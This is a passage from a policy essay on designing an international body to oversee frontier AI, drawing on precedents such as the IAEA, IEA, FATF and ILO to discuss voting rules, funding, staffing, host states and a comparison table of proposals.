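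This record is a good argument against having a General Assembly committee supervise developers, but a weaker one against creating an agency with its own treaty, since ICAO and the IAEA both do technical work that the Assembly could not. The IAEA also gives technically advanced states a secure place on its board without a veto. The outgoing board reserves seats, usually 13 of the 35, for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other members.

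An agency of this kind would still depend on the Security Council for enforcement. In 2024, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed in the General Assembly that no single state should have a veto in the Council. This would matter in an AI case, but the five permanent members would have to ratify the change. The Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, a more modest safeguard that members have often ignored.

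The G7 could act faster, because its members are few and closely aligned, but it excludes China. The G20 includes both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil and South Africa. It has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so it is better suited to founding a body than to running one. In April 2009, seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 leaders turned a forum of mostly rich countries into the Financial Stability Board, with China as a member. They could do this quickly because the board makes recommendations and has no treaty powers.

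### A coalition of willing states

A coalition could start without waiting for Washington and Beijing. Its supporters can point to two bodies that governments founded within months:

- The International Energy Agency (IEA) began work in November 1974, about a year after Arab states cut oil supplies to the United States and some of its allies. Sixteen countries signed its founding agreement.
- The Financial Action Task Force published its forty recommendations in April 1990, nine months after the G7 created it.

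In both cases the founders were similar countries with a common problem, and the OECD was able to provide offices and staff. An AI coalition could likewise grow out of the network of national testing institutes.

The IEA's founders also found a way to avoid long debates in an emergency. Under the agreement, the agency's staff determine whether oil supplies have fallen by a set percentage, and the members' emergency measures then take effect unless a large majority votes to stop them. An AI body could treat a serious incident similarly, for example by letting a staff finding start a thirty-day standstill that members would have to vote to end. Governments would accept this more readily if the criteria for an AI incident were as easy to measure as oil supplies, but they aren't yet.

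Both organisations formed quickly, but without some important countries. France stayed out of the IEA until 1992, although the agency is based in Paris, and China, now the world's largest oil importer, has only associate status. China joined the Financial Action Task Force in 2007, eighteen years after the task force was founded. A coalition on AI might wait just as long for the most important countries to join.

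In the meantime, a coalition could influence non-members through its markets and supplies. Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that manufacturers need for advanced chips, and both governments are listed as signatories in the Dutch copy of the Paris Call. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is harder to include because it isn't a UN member and Beijing opposes its membership in organisations of states. The World Trade Organization avoided the question of statehood by admitting Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China. A coalition that wants to control chips could copy this wording, but would need to agree on it early if it hopes China will join later.

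### Votes for companies and civil society

Governments don't own most frontier models and may not represent the people an accident would harm, so the body could also give votes to non-government delegates. The main precedent is the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference, and each delegate votes individually. Governments therefore have half the votes. A labour convention binds only the states that ratify it.

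Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, adapted this idea in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), written eight days after the signing in Shanghai. His design uses the name WAICO but is much stronger than anything China has announced. States would adopt binding safety standards and monitor compliance, starting with a general treaty and adding stricter protocols as they reached agreement. An advisory civil society council would give an equal voice to governments, developers and affected communities, while states would make the binding decisions.

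A vote on the earlier finding shows the reason for that limit. Suppose each of the three groups has ten votes, and adopting the finding takes sixteen. All ten developers vote against it because they fear similar findings about themselves, and governments support it by six to four. The finding then passes only if all ten community representatives support it. If developers could speak but not vote, adoption would take eleven of the remaining twenty votes, so the six governments in favor would need only five community representatives to join them.

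Defenders of a vote for developers can reply that companies comply more willingly with rules they helped to write, and that few other people understand how to train these models. Both points are convincing for votes on technical standards, but they don't justify letting a company vote on its own case or a competitor's. ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union benefit from industry's expertise without giving companies the final decision.

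Civil society groups could also have the right to start a case instead of a vote on its outcome. Under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information and public participation, members of the public may complain directly to a committee of independent experts that a state has broken its obligations. A similar right could bring the body information from hospitals, employees and researchers whose governments would rather not accuse an ally. But someone has to decide which groups count as civil society, and organisations from rich countries can more easily afford to attend.

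### Money, staff and headquarters

The body would need money that neither a developer nor a single government could withdraw. If it used the UN's current scale of contributions, the United States would pay 22% of the body's budget and China 20%, so the two countries under closest review would together provide more than two-fifths. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. The WHO's members had already cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth, largely because they expected to lose American money.

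A fee on training runs would spread the cost differently. If a chip-hour costs $2, the 62.5 million chip-hours of the earlier run would cost $125 million, and a 1% fee would raise $1.25 million. The body would need eighty such runs a year to collect $100 million, roughly what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends. It would also lose income whenever it recommended stopping a run. The International Maritime Organization avoids that problem by charging states mainly by the size of their merchant fleets. An AI body could charge states by the computing power on their territory, whether or not anyone was using it to train a model.

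Huang would add a shared pool of computing power and a fund for technology transfer, paid for by advanced states. The body should keep that fund separate from its review budget, because otherwise a donor that disliked a finding could threaten both.

The body may find it harder to recruit staff than to raise money. Frontier developers can pay engineers several times what an international organisation offers, and a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient. Requiring reviewers to wait before joining a developer would help, but would make recruitment harder still. The chemical weapons inspectorate generally limits its staff to seven years, which brings in new people, but a similar limit at an AI body would push experienced evaluators back towards the companies. The body could borrow staff from national testing institutes, though other governments might then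 suspect them of reporting to their own governments. Mixed teams and written conflict-of-interest rules would reduce these problems but not remove them.

The host country also has some influence, because it controls who can enter. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved part of its session from New York to Geneva so that he could speak. Inspectors who had to travel within days could not wait for a visa dispute to be resolved. The United States and China would find it easier to accept a headquarters in a smaller country, like those of the IAEA in Vienna and the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, than one in San Francisco or Shanghai.

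The host must also protect the body's secrets. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the chemical weapons inspectorate's wireless network from a car beside its building. A body that stored details of frontier models would be an even more attractive target, which is another reason to leave most of the evidence where the inspectors found it.

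### States without frontier AI

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same conference, Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself" as the voice of countries falling behind in AI. China is offering these countries founding membership and practical help, while the American proposal reported by Bloomberg centred on leading governments.

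Equal votes would give countries without frontier developers considerable power under majority rule, but very little in a council of two. These countries can benefit without controlling every decision. Australia's experience with Medicare suggests that a right to be told promptly about an incident may be worth more to them than a vote on a training run abroad. Small states could also have a right to request a review and reserved places on inspection teams. Changes to the body's rules could require a separate majority of these states, modelled on the Montreal Protocol.

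A large membership with equal votes would make the United States more reluctant to join. Supporters of a universal body can answer that other states could withhold the customers, data centres and minerals that developers need. That influence is real, but it is spread across countries that often compete for the same investment, so using it would take a good deal of coordination.

### The main designs side by side

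| Design | Trigger | Access | Role of consent | Consequence of refusal | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution in the Call for Control | A model crosses a capability threshold | To "enable verification", with no method given | States would have to found and join it | None proposed | None proposed |
| OpenAI's American-led body | None reported | Shared information on risks | Governments choose to join | None reported | American leadership, with no voting rule reported |
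| WAICO, as announced | No reviews announced | No inspections announced | States sign, then ratify or accept | None announced | None announced |
| Huang's stronger WAICO | High-risk civilian AI | Compliance monitoring and a facility for testing models | States accept a general treaty, then stricter protocols | Enforcement of binding rules, without specified penalties | States vote as equals; developers and communities advise |
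| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A compute threshold, then tests | Tests during development, and audits of security and management | States join, and must then act on an institute's judgment | The host government must impose a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National institutes judge; no procedure if they disagree |
| Certification by Trager and colleagues | Assessment of a state's AI regulation | The state's laws and regulator, not usually its developers | Each state decides whether to seek a certificate | Loss of markets, and possibly of chips | The organisation certifies; members restrict trade |
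| Belfield's agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Monitoring of companies and data centres | Tests of models, a chip registry and audits of data centres | States join, partly for the benefits | No new advanced chips | The agency judges compliance; members control exports |
| MIRI draft | Runs above 10^22 FLOP, and undeclared chip clusters | Monitored data centres, and inspectors within 24 hours | Needed to join, but non-members can also become targets | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | The United States and China must both agree, but any party may strike alone |
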